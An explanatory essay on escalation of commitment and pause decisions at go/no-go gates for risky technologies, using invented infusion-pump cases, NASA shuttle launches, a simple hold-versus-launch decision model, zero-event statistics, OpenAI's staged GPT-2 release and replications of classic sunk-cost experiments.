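# Escalation of commitment and decisions to pause in the staged release of high-risk technologies

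## What is decided at a go/no-go gate, and when does going ahead count as escalation?

Organisations usually introduce dangerous technologies, such as rockets, drugs, medical devices and the most capable AI models, in stages, and decide before each stage whether to go ahead. Sometimes they go ahead despite a known problem. One explanation is what psychologists and management researchers call escalation of commitment, in which people continue or increase their investment in a chosen course after bad news, when stopping would be the better choice on the available evidence. But there are other explanations, and going ahead can be the right decision, so going ahead with a known problem is not always escalation.

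### A meeting about a pump

In an invented case, a company has developed an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, and five hospitals have used it for three months. The company plans to ship it to fifty more on Monday. On the Thursday before, six people meet to decide whether to go ahead. The chief engineer reports that the alarm, which should sound when the tube blocks, stayed silent in 3 of 3,000 simulated blockages, and she doesn't know why. She asks for a six-week delay. The sales director points out that the fifty hospitals have already trained their nurses. The company has spent $8 million on the pump, and the man chairing the meeting persuaded the board to pay for it.

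This meeting is a go/no-go gate, a planned point at which named people decide whether a project may enter its next stage. NASA's *NID 7120 148*, an interim directive on managing space flight projects, calls the gates between project phases Key Decision Points. NASA holds another gate, the Flight Readiness Review, closer to launch. Kohut and Cohen (2013), in *Getting to "Yes"*, describe how the team gathers in one room about two weeks before the launch date, reports area by area, and ends by declaring "go" or "no-go". Engineers have mostly studied and resolved the technical issues before the review. The pump meeting is harder because one issue is still open.

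Suppose the company wrote down a year ago that the alarm must sound in all 3,000 simulated blockages before the pump leaves the pilot hospitals. This is a readiness criterion, a condition set in writing beforehand that a project should meet before it passes the gate. The pump has not met it. The panel can still say go, but it must then grant a waiver, which is a formal decision to pass the gate despite an unmet readiness criterion. NASA defines a waiver as a "documented authorization", and where a departure from a requirement adds risk, the directive asks for evidence that someone has officially accepted that risk. A waiver can be legitimate, because people who write criteria a year ahead will get some of them wrong. Without a written criterion, there would be nothing to waive, and the six panel members would only be debating whether 3 failures in 3,000 is a lot.

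A staged release makes a technology available to successively larger or less restricted groups, such as five hospitals first and fifty later, with a decision between stages. AI developers also stage releases, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text-generating model. According to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI did this so that findings from the smaller versions could inform decisions about the larger ones. Solaiman (2023) reports in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the process took nine months and covered four model sizes.

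Staged release helps most while the developer can still reverse it. If outsiders can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can update or withdraw it for everyone at once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this as a reason to start with a small group. The developer loses this control once outsiders have the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but Solaiman reports that they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage. The gate before the last reversible step therefore deserves the most attention.

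"Go" and "no-go" suggest that the panel has two answers available. It has at least five besides a plain go:

| Decision | What it would mean for the pump |
|---|---|
| Pause | Shipping stops while the engineers look for the fault, and resumes if the alarm passes the test |
| Delay | The shipping date moves by six weeks, whatever the engineers find |
| Restricted release | Ten of the fifty hospitals get the pump, for use only where a nurse watches the patient |
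| Rollback | The five pilot hospitals go back to their old pumps |
| Cancellation | The company gives up the pump and does not intend to return to it |

A pause is a temporary stop to training, testing, internal use or release, with the intention of resuming if conditions are met, whereas a delay has only an end date. The engineer's "six weeks" could be either, and the panel ought to ask her which she means. If the company ships in week six without an answer about the alarm, the wait will only have made the release later.

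### What counts as escalation

Whether a decision to go ahead at a gate counts as escalation depends on the definition, and definitions differ slightly. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes a cycle in which someone suffers a setback, sees that a larger commitment to the same course might recoup the loss, makes it, and so becomes locked in. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Brockner, 1992) describes escalation as "the tendency for decision makers to persist with failing courses of action". These decision makers have already invested something, have heard bad news, cannot be sure that more effort will succeed, and are free to stop.

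Somebody could fit that description and be right to continue. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, close the gap by requiring that objective evidence suggests that staying the course is unwise. Joined together, the definitions give a four-part test:

1. The decision maker had made an earlier commitment to the course.
2. Clear bad news about it had arrived.
3. There was a real option to stop.
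4. Continuing was the worse choice on what was then known.

All four conditions have to hold. The last is the hardest to show, and people who accuse others of escalation tend to skip it.

Bad news is "clear" enough when a reasonable person hearing it would see that the case for continuing had to be made afresh. For example, three silent alarms are clear enough when the criterion is none. Requiring the news to be beyond dispute would exclude most of the situations in which people persist too long. In a laboratory study by Hantula and Bragger (1999), *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, people whose early results had been ambiguous escalated when losses came, while people whose early results had been unambiguous did not.

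Sunk cost, which is often confused with escalation itself, is money, time or effort already spent that no present decision can recover. The $8 million is an example, because the company has lost it whether it ships on Monday or never ships. It should not affect Thursday's decision. If it does, it can cause escalation. Other causes covered in the review of the evidence by Sleesman and colleagues (2012) include personal responsibility for the original decision and nearness to completion, both of which apply strongly to the chairman.

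### One case that passes and one that does not

In the pump example, suppose the fifty hospitals expect about 500 blocked tubes a week between them. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, six weeks of use would bring about three blockages with no alarm. That estimate is extrapolated from only three failures, so the true figure could well be one or eight. The hospitals' old pumps work and have a reliable alarm, so patients lose nothing by waiting. Waiting would cost the company $400,000 in late sales. The chairman grants the waiver, saying that $8 million is a lot to leave sitting in a warehouse.

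He had already committed himself, had the bad news in front of him, and could have waited. Waiting was also plainly better, unless one thinks that $400,000 justifies about three patients going without their drug while nobody notices. Shipping was therefore escalation, and would have been even if by luck all three patients came to no harm. His remark about the warehouse is evidence of why he shipped, but the decision was wrong because waiting was better.

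A second company has a different pump at a similar gate. The pump has met every readiness criterion except a six-month battery test, which has two months left and has had no failures so far. The company's engineers estimate a 1 in 50 chance of a dangerous battery fault. The old pumps in the waiting hospitals have a known defect and overdose about one patient a month. The panel grants a waiver, and the company ships the new pump. Five weeks later a battery catches fire and a patient dies.

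The second panel took a reasonable gamble that turned out badly, although newspapers would probably report it much like the chairman's decision, since both involved a missed criterion, a waiver and a victim. The panel's test was unfinished, whereas the chairman's had failed, and the panel weighed a 1-in-50 chance of a fault against two overdoses that it had every reason to expect. Staw himself worried that researchers might merely be applying the label "escalation" to decisions that turned out badly, and the only protection against that is to reconstruct what the panel knew on the day.

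### Other reasons for going ahead

Schedule pressure is the easiest thing to mistake for escalation. It comes from the expected consequences of missing a date, whereas escalation comes from an earlier commitment, so a manager who joined the company yesterday can feel schedule pressure but hardly any pressure to escalate. The sales director with her fifty trained hospitals is applying schedule pressure. Even people who were there can find its effect hard to trace. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the space shuttle programme when Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, insisted afterwards that the press could never have goaded NASA into a launch decision, but he also wrote that constant ridicule over earlier postponements had a tangible effect on the mood. Both statements can be true. In most meetings, schedule pressure and pressure from earlier commitments occur together.

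Going ahead in ignorance of a problem also looks like escalation from outside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that relevant concerns among contractors and lower-level NASA staff did not adequately reach the top two levels of management responsible for the launch. Those managers therefore lacked the clear bad news that escalation requires, though the people below them who did hear the concerns may be a different case. Training executives to ignore sunk costs would not fix this kind of reporting failure.

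Persistence can also be sensible. Northcraft (1986) points out that in projects with large up-front costs, a small finishing expense often yields a large return, even if the project never earns back its total cost. Suppose a firm has spent $9 million, needs $1 million to finish, and will then earn $3 million. The project as a whole loses $7 million, but finishing leaves the firm $2 million better off than stopping. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a model of repeated investment decisions that reproduces the pattern of continued spending after losses without any decision error. Rising spending on a failing project is therefore weak evidence of escalation until someone has examined what return each further payment could be expected to bring.

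Ordinary risk-taking with a known fault is harder to classify, as a launch of the shuttle Discovery shows. In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted "no-go" because insulating foam could break away from parts of the external fuel tank and damage the heat shield, as it had on Columbia, which was lost with its crew in 2003. The administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch anyway. According to a SpaceNews editorial published before the flight, officials estimated that a fix would take about six months, and Griffin reasoned that if the crew found irreparable damage in orbit, they could wait on the space station for rescue. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that O'Connor and Scolese added handwritten notes to the flight certificate saying they did not oppose the launch, because the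 crew could take refuge on the station.

NASA had a commitment, bad news and an option to wait, so whether the launch was escalation depends on whether it was the worse choice given what NASA knew. The editorial argued that it was not, partly because NASA had to finish the station before retiring the shuttles in 2010, which is schedule pressure openly stated as a reason. It also conceded that the rescue shuttle would have the same foam problem and that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off. On these facts, the decision looks more like a risk taken knowingly than like escalation, but that judgment depends heavily on the refuge, without which the launch would be very hard to defend. CBS News' *Return to Flight* recorded Discovery's safe landing after nearly thirteen days, but the landing does not settle whether the decision was sound, since a flight with a small chance of disaster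 will usually land safely.

### Two ways to be wrong

The decision at a gate can be a mistaken go, which means proceeding when one should have stopped, or a mistaken hold, which means stopping when one should have proceeded. The second pump company would have made a mistaken hold if it had waited two months while the old pumps overdosed patients. Escalation can cause a mistaken go, but so can ignorance, haste and calculation errors.

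*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) includes both errors in a theory of how organisations like NASA fail, calling them type I and type II. Which is which depends on whether one starts by assuming that the system is safe or unsafe, so the plain names are clearer. Heimann's later book, *Acceptable Risks*, adds the US Food and Drug Administration and its handling of new AIDS drugs, where a mistaken go could expose patients to a harmful drug and a mistaken hold could deny them one that would have helped. A mistaken go is more visible because it can end in an accident and an inquiry, while the people hurt by a mistaken hold may never learn that a treatment was waiting. An agency held responsible only for accidents will therefore come to favour holding, while a company judged mainly on its sales will come to favour going ahead.

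### Losing money and harming people

Most research on escalation concerns projects that lose their owner money, whereas a safety gate concerns harm that may fall on others. The founding experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), had 240 business students play out a corporate investment decision. Its result is less secure than its fame suggests, because of the two replications listed on FORRT's page about the study, one had mixed results and one failed.

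When a company keeps funding a failing product, the company itself loses money. If the pump company ships on Monday, it keeps its $400,000, but a patient bears the risk of the silent alarm. We therefore can't judge whether continuing was "the worse choice" until we decide whose losses count. If only the company's do, shipping may well be the better choice. A decision at a safety gate should also count losses to people who have no say in it and have not agreed to the risk.

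At a safety gate, the commitment that can escalate is the number of people exposed to the hazard, and a company can raise that number without spending more money. In an investment experiment, the person who escalates is the one who puts in more money. A reader who applies that definition to the pump meeting might wrongly conclude that the engineer is escalating, because her six weeks would add to the project's cost.

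Financial losses appear in the accounts, but a safety warning, such as three silences on a test bench, is often about harm that has not happened yet, so a committed manager can dispute it for a long time. This may make escalation worse at safety gates than in the investment experiments. Alternatively, the thought of killing a patient may stop people who would have continued if only shareholders' money were at stake. Experiments with pretend budgets cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

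## When is it right to go ahead with a known problem?

A decision to go ahead was escalation only if it was the worse choice given what people knew at the time, and showing that takes some arithmetic. In the simplest useful model, a panel suspects a fault and can either launch now or hold for more tests.

### A model of the choice

Let B be the benefit of launching, p the chance that the fault is real, and H the harm it will do if it is. On average, launching now is worth

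B − p·H

Holding costs c, which covers late sales, the engineers' time and whatever users lose by waiting. In return, the tests find a real fault with probability d, and the engineers then fix it at cost f. If the tests find nothing, the panel launches anyway, and a real fault that the tests missed still does its harm. Holding is therefore worth

B − c − p·d·f − p·(1 − d)·H

Subtracting one from the other shows that holding is better when

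p·d·(H − f) > c

The left side is the harm that the tests prevent on average, less the cost of the repairs. B drops out because this panel eventually launches under both options. If B is small, the panel should also consider cancelling. Sunk cost does not appear, which agrees with Arkes and Blumer's 1985 rule that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions".

Suppose p is 0.05, d is 0.8, H is 1,000, f is 50 and c is 20, with harm and money in the same units. (Putting a price on injuries is contentious, but a panel that won't do it openly will still do it implicitly when it votes.) The gain from holding is 0.05 × 0.8 × (1,000 − 50) = 38, which is more than the cost of 20, so the panel should hold.

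Nobody will know that p is 0.05, so it helps to calculate how low p would have to be for launching to be the better choice. The break-even value is 20 ÷ (0.8 × 950), or about 0.026. Two engineers who put the chance at 4% and 10% don't need to settle their disagreement, because holding is better at either estimate. If their estimates are 1% and 5%, they would make different decisions, so the disagreement is worth an afternoon of discussion.

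People tend to argue less about d, the share of real faults the tests would find, although it matters just as much. If d is only 40%, the gain from holding drops to 19, and launching is very slightly better. An engineer who asks to hold for six weeks should therefore say what she will do in that time and how likely it is to find a real fault.

Suppose the panel pauses the launch and the tests find nothing. The chance of a real fault falls from 5% to about 1%, and a second, equally good round of tests would gain about 8 at a cost of 20. The panel should then launch, even though there is still about a 1% chance of a serious fault and an engineer can truthfully say that she never fully understood the problem.

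The same reasoning applies to the company whose new pump had an unfinished battery test while the old pumps overdosed a patient a month. Waiting two months would have meant two more overdoses, and the chance of a battery fault was 1 in 50. Even if the rest of the test was certain to reveal any fault and the repair was free, waiting made sense only if a fault would do at least as much harm as a hundred overdoses.

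### When somebody else bears the harm

Now suppose the developer will bear only a tenth of H, because the rest falls on people who can't sue or never find out what hurt them. The developer's own H is 100, so its gain from holding is 0.05 × 0.8 × 50 = 2, against the same cost of 20, and it launches. For society as a whole, holding still gains 38 at a cost of 20, so the launch is a mistake.

This company could go ahead when holding would be better for society, even if nobody there is irrational or attached to the project. By its own accounts, holding is worth the money only if it thinks the fault is at least 50% likely, whereas society's threshold is 2.6%. With these numbers, holding would be in the company's interest only if it bore at least 55% of the harm. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* models investment in a resource with environmental value and shows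 a similar gap, with private decision makers investing more than is best for society.

A developer can also overlook the harm a hold causes. If people waiting for the product would lose 30 during the hold and the developer doesn't count it, the total loss from holding is 50 rather than 20. That exceeds 38, so launching is right for society too. Counting only the harm a launch might do, and not the harm a hold might do, is likely to produce mistaken holds.

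### Steps that can't be undone

H also depends on whether the company can recall the product. Suppose it can recall every unit after the first few accidents, so that a real fault does harm worth 100 and then costs 50 to fix. The total loss is then 150 instead of 1,000, and the gain from holding falls to 4, so the panel should launch and keep watch. This assumes that the recall works and happens quickly.

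If the company can't take the product back, another advantage of waiting is that the panel may learn that it shouldn't launch at all. Take a product that brings in 100 if it is safe and loses 500 if it isn't, with a 90% chance that it is safe. Launching now is worth 90 − 50 = 40 on average. That is more than zero, so the panel will launch if it thinks its only choice is between launching now and never launching. But suppose that waiting costs 10 and reveals whether the product is safe. The panel can then wait and launch only if the product is safe, which is worth 90 − 10 = 80 on average.

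In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered developing a natural area that had uncertain value and could not be restored afterwards. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, this value is 50 because the information avoids a loss of 500 one time in ten.

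In their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the related argument that a firm may do better to postpone an investment that would pay on average, because investing uses up the option to wait. Fisher (1997) examined how this idea relates to Arrow and Fisher's in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In the example, the two values differ only by the cost of waiting. Arrow and Fisher's is 50, the value of the information, and Dixit and Pindyck's is 40, the amount by which waiting beats launching at once.

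Quasi-option value is a strong argument for holding, but it exists only when all three conditions listed by the OECD are met: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Waiting can have irreversible effects too. A patient who dies while a drug is under review can't benefit from it later, and a company that waits may lose its market to a rival.

### When past spending is a reason to persist

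The model leaves out sunk costs, but some economists think it is often sensible to consider them. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that doing so can be rational because past spending carries information, reputations are at stake, and money and time are limited.

The most persuasive argument for continuing is that failed attempts can provide useful information. Suppose the silent alarm on the infusion pump must be caused by a fault in one of eight components, each equally likely, and that checking one takes a week. The chance of finding the fault in the first week is 1 in 8. After six weeks without finding it, two components remain, and the chance of finding it in the next week is 1 in 2. A manager who stopped the search then to avoid wasting more money would be making a mistake.

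Failure can also be a reason to stop. If the engineers' usual method finds most faults within a fortnight, six weeks without success suggest that it can't find this one. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay that defends much apparent sunk-cost behaviour, quotes an earlier version of the paper by McAfee and his colleagues on this point. In their model, past investment is irrelevant to the decision only if the hazard, the chance that the next bit of effort succeeds, is exactly constant.

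Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics* (2011), offer an explanation based on poor memory. Someone who has forgotten the details of an old forecast may still remember how much the company spent because of it, and a large sum suggests that the forecast was good. I doubt this helps much at a safety gate, where the panel can look up the forecast.

O'Brien and Folta (2009) add that staying in an industry has option value. A firm that leaves gives up the chance to profit if conditions improve, so it can be right to stay for a while even when staying has a negative expected value. McAfee and his colleagues point out that limited means can also justify continuing, since a firm with $1 million left may be able to finish its old project but not to start a better one.

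Reputation is a weaker defence for persisting, at least to anyone but the manager. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) begins with a manager who buys expensive equipment, soon learns of other equipment that would do the job more cheaply, and refuses to switch. In the paper's explanation, he knows things his employer doesn't, and switching would reveal something unflattering about his judgement. If the employer had the same information, the manager would have nothing to hide and no reason to persist. His choice is rational for him but harms the firm, much as the developer's launch harmed the public in the earlier example.

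All these arguments, except those about reputation and limited means, work by changing the estimates in the model. A new employee who has read the whole file should therefore reach the same answer as the person who spent the money. If their answers differ, the person who spent the money should be able to say what he knows that isn't in the file.

The arguments for continuing a project also don't carry over easily to releasing its product. O'Brien and Folta's reasoning would support keeping the pump's engineers together through a bad year. But when the decision is whether to ship the pump to fifty hospitals, the option worth preserving is usually the option to wait.

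### What a small first release can show

A panel that can't settle the value of p by argument can often release the product to a few users and see what happens. If nothing goes wrong, the result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended statisticians' "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications. Under this rule, if an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

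The rule gives the highest true rate at which a clean record would not be very surprising. If the rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the exact limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

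10,000 uses without an incident are compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000. If the product then reaches 100 million uses, that rate means 30,000 incidents. To bring the limit down to ten incidents in 100 million uses, the developer would first need 30 million uses without an incident, which is too many for a small release.

The infusion pump shows how easily a pilot can miss a fault. At the rate assumed for the fifty hospitals, the five pilot hospitals would have had about 650 blocked tubes in three months. An alarm that fails once in a thousand blockages has a 52% chance of working all 650 times. The company found the fault only because someone ran 3,000 simulated blockages on a bench.

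Clinical trials are the best-known form of staged testing. A new drug usually goes first to dozens of volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, then to thousands, and monitoring continues after approval. Some trials also have stopping boundaries, which are statistical limits at which the trial must end early. The illustrative sizes below show what each stage can rule out if a particular side effect never appears.

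| People treated without the side effect | 95% upper limit on its rate | Cases per million patients at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

This is why regulators go on collecting reports after a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulatory guidance can overstate the frequency of a side effect that turns up only after approval. The guidance tells companies to estimate the frequency with the rule of three, using the number of people in the trials who did not have the side effect. The label could then suggest a frequency of about one in a thousand for a side effect that actually affects one patient in a million.

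A panel shouldn't simply put the upper limit into the decision model as p, because it is not an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that doing so to be conservative may backfire, and recommends combining the clean record with whatever else people know. Without other knowledge, the estimate depends on one's starting assumptions. If every possible rate was equally likely beforehand, 10,000 clean uses give an average rate of about 1 in 10,000, or 10,000 incidents in 100 million uses. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that.

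*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. A panel that adds up the upper limits for twenty separate faults, none of which has ever occurred, may overestimate the total risk so much that it holds a release that should go ahead.

In other respects the rule is too optimistic, because it assumes that somebody would have noticed any incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If only one incident in ten is noticed, the limit is ten times higher, and 10,000 uses with no reported incidents are compatible with 300,000 incidents in 100 million uses.

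The rule also assumes that later uses will resemble the early ones. Pilot hospitals are often keen volunteers with the manufacturer's engineers available by phone, while a later hospital may have a tired night shift and an agency nurse who missed the training. The rule further assumes that the early uses are independent, which they may not be. We learn less from ten thousand uses by twenty nurses than from ten thousand uses by ten thousand nurses, because each nurse tends to do the same thing every time.

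Deliberate misuse is harder to predict than an accidental fault such as a blocked tube, because someone who wants to misuse an AI model tries to defeat its safeguards, learns from failure and may tell others what worked. A patient attacker also has good reason to do nothing during a small first release, when the developer is watching most closely. The rate of harm can therefore be zero for months and then jump in a week, which no formula based on a constant rate can allow for.

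Some harms are so severe that even a very low rate matters. If one incident could kill thousands of people, an incident-free pilot of any practical size provides little evidence that the rate is low enough. The case for launching then has to rest on other evidence, such as deliberate attempts to make the product fail.

### GPT-2 as an example

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 ran into most of these difficulties. The company released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped this would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

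In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could plausibly change that plan. This resembles a readiness criterion, although OpenAI didn't say how serious a finding would have to be to do so. OpenAI also said that a usable detector of machine-written text would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

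OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November despite known problems. The detector caught about 95% of the model's output, but OpenAI said it was not accurate enough to use on its own. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on chosen texts) to produce propaganda.

OpenAI's decision to release the full model looks reasonable given what it knew at the time. H here was only the extra harm from the last increase in size, and people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the full model would have prevented less harm than if OpenAI had been the only source. Another few months of the same monitoring seemed unlikely to reveal much, so d seemed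 low.

OpenAI's statement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" deserves less weight. It was close to a count of zero, but nobody knew the total number of uses, and people who run a model on their own computers don't report to its developer. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of all threats. Each stage also released a different model, whereas every hospital in a staged rollout gets the same pump. The lack of strong evidence of misuse of the 774-million-parameter version was therefore only indirect evidence about a version twice its size.

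A staged release also reveals little if its stages are short or the wrong people take part. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly because outside auditors may otherwise fear losing it if they publish unflattering findings.

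Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI said it kept to its original plan so that others would have a test case of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". I think Clark's argument was stronger, since rehearsing on a fairly harmless model had few downsides, though a sceptic could call it persistence for its own sake.

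Once OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in November, it could no longer make decisions about the model on everyone's behalf. A developer can't recall the copies on private machines, even if it takes down its own. Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting is therefore strongest when the next step is to publish a dangerous model's weights, provided that someone uses the wait to learn something.

### Launches that nobody investigates

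Such decisions are hard to judge afterwards because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once we know it happened. After an accident, readers see a memo that put the chance of failure at 2% as a prediction of the accident, and forget that its author thought the launch would probably be fine.

Most of the evidence needed for comparison is also missing. Suppose 1,000 panels each face a fault with a 2% chance of being real, with the other numbers the same as in the first example. Since 2% is below the break-even figure of 2.6%, all of them rightly launch. Twenty launches end in disaster, and investigators find that managers had overruled a warning in every case. The other 980 panels overruled the same warning, but nobody wrote a report on them because nothing happened.

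Of these warnings, 98% came to nothing, though a reader of only the twenty inquiries would think a warning was an almost certain sign of disaster. Launching also cost less than holding would have. The disasters cost 20,000 in all. If every panel had held, the total would have been 24,800: 20,000 for the tests, 800 to fix the sixteen faults they found, and 4,000 in harm from the four they missed.

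This doesn't excuse any particular launch. The panels might have been wrong about the 2% chance, and a company with a reason to launch will be tempted to find a number below the threshold. But we can't tell whether the panels were wrong from accidents alone. Someone also has to count the warnings that preceded uneventful launches, and compare how often the feared fault turned out to be real with the odds people gave before the answer was known.

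## Why do people persist with a failing course?

Laboratory experiments can provide a comparison that accident inquiries lack, because inquiries leave out warnings that were not followed by an accident. In an experiment, a researcher gives many people the same decision, changes one fact for some of them, and counts how many continue. Psychologists have studied decisions about failing projects this way since the 1970s. They have proposed several reasons why people persist, though some of the most famous results have replicated poorly.

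### Staw's two decisions

In Staw's 1976 experiment, business students played an executive at a fictitious company with falling earnings. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Five years later in the story, the student could split another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion.

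About half the students made the first choice themselves, while the rest read that somebody else had made it. Some students learned that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other division's losses had grown, and others learned the opposite. These two differences produced four groups, and Staw compared how much of the $20 million each group gave to the division that had received the original $10 million.

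*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had chosen a division themselves and seen it fail gave it 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million. Those who had seen their chosen division succeed gave it 46.0%, or about $9 million. The effect of bad news was weaker among students who had not made the first choice. Personal responsibility for a failure seemed to make people put more money into it.

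The experiment showed that responsibility changed the students' decisions, but this is not escalation under the four-part test unless continuing was the worse choice, and nobody can say that it was. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more from the next dollar, so they could have defended funding either one.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing even that result. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's case materials but changed the investment to advertising or product design, and had every student make the first choice. Across seven comparisons with 365 students in total, students gave the original division an average of 54.1% of the money after bad results and about 55% after good ones. The same paper reports that Singer and Singer repeated Staw's strongest condition in the mid-1980s with 96 people,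 who gave the failing project 46% of the money, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, varied both responsibility and results, as Staw had, with 365 Polish-speaking participants. People gave somewhat more to projects that were doing well, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. The paper describes this preference as consistent with Staw's findings, but the students in Staw's experiment who were responsible for the first choice gave more to projects that were doing badly.

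Białek and colleagues left out the step in which Staw's responsible students had to justify their first choice in writing. This may matter, because a manager who has written a proposal to the board may feel more bound by it than one who has only ticked a box. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Armstrong's students also wrote down their reasons and still gave no more after bad news.

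Other tests have given Staw's findings more support. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior*, a 1996 test with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, although escalation could occur without them. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for the 1976 findings. Responsibility probably makes some people persist in some circumstances, but the gap of nearly 19 percentage points in Staw's experiment is not a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

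### An unfinished aircraft and a season of plays

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied past spending rather than responsibility. They asked students to imagine being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a radar-invisible plane that was faster and much more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish its own plane.

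A second group read about the same rival plane, but in their version the company had not started building its own. An employee had suggested spending the last $1 million of its research funds on one. Only 10 of 60 students agreed. Some of them might have expected a $1 million plane to be shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer raised the figure to $10 million for another 60 students. Again, 10 agreed.

Arkes and Blumer's theatre study used real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15, or a discounted $13 or $8. The researchers dropped six who had bought tickets as couples, which left 54. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably.

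This result is more fragile than the aircraft one. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if Arkes and Blumer had tested for effects in both directions, not just the predicted one. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd because people who had paid $13 would have wasted more money by staying at home than people who had paid $8.

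Another of their studies is even weaker. Students imagined having bought ski trips for $100 and $50 on the same weekend, and expecting to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip, apparently to avoid wasting the larger sum. But when other students imagined winning a free trip to either place, 44 of 86 chose the one worth $100. They had spent nothing, so perhaps they took the price as a sign of quality, and some of the first group may have done so too.

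### Telling the explanations apart

There are at least five possible explanations for why the 41 students wanted to finish the plane. Each predicts that a different change to the story would make people more willing to stop.

| Change to the aircraft story | Explanation that predicts more people would stop |
|---|---|
| A new president, who never backed the plane, makes the decision | Self-justification |
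| The company has spent far less, but the plane is still 90% complete | Sunk cost effect |
| The president already regards the money as gone | Loss framing |
| The company has spent just as much, but the plane is only half complete | Nearness to completion |
| The president must use an outsider's estimate of the plane's chances | Over-optimistic reading of the news |

According to the self-justification account, people continue because stopping would mean admitting that their first decision was wrong. Brockner (1992) includes people's self-identities among the things they invest in a course of action. Arkes and Blumer tested the self-justification account by changing the decision-maker in their aircraft story from "you" to "Acme Airlines". The share of students who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%, so personal involvement seems to matter. But only 2 of 37 students (5%) would start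 the plane when Acme had not yet spent anything, so most of the effect remained when students had no decision of their own to defend.

Self-justification also doesn't easily explain the interpersonal sunk cost effect, in which people treat other people's spending somewhat like their own. Olivola (2018) studied this effect in eight experiments with 6,076 participants. People will, for example, keep eating a bland cake because someone else put time, effort and money into it. A new chairman could therefore feel bound by the $8 million his predecessor spent.

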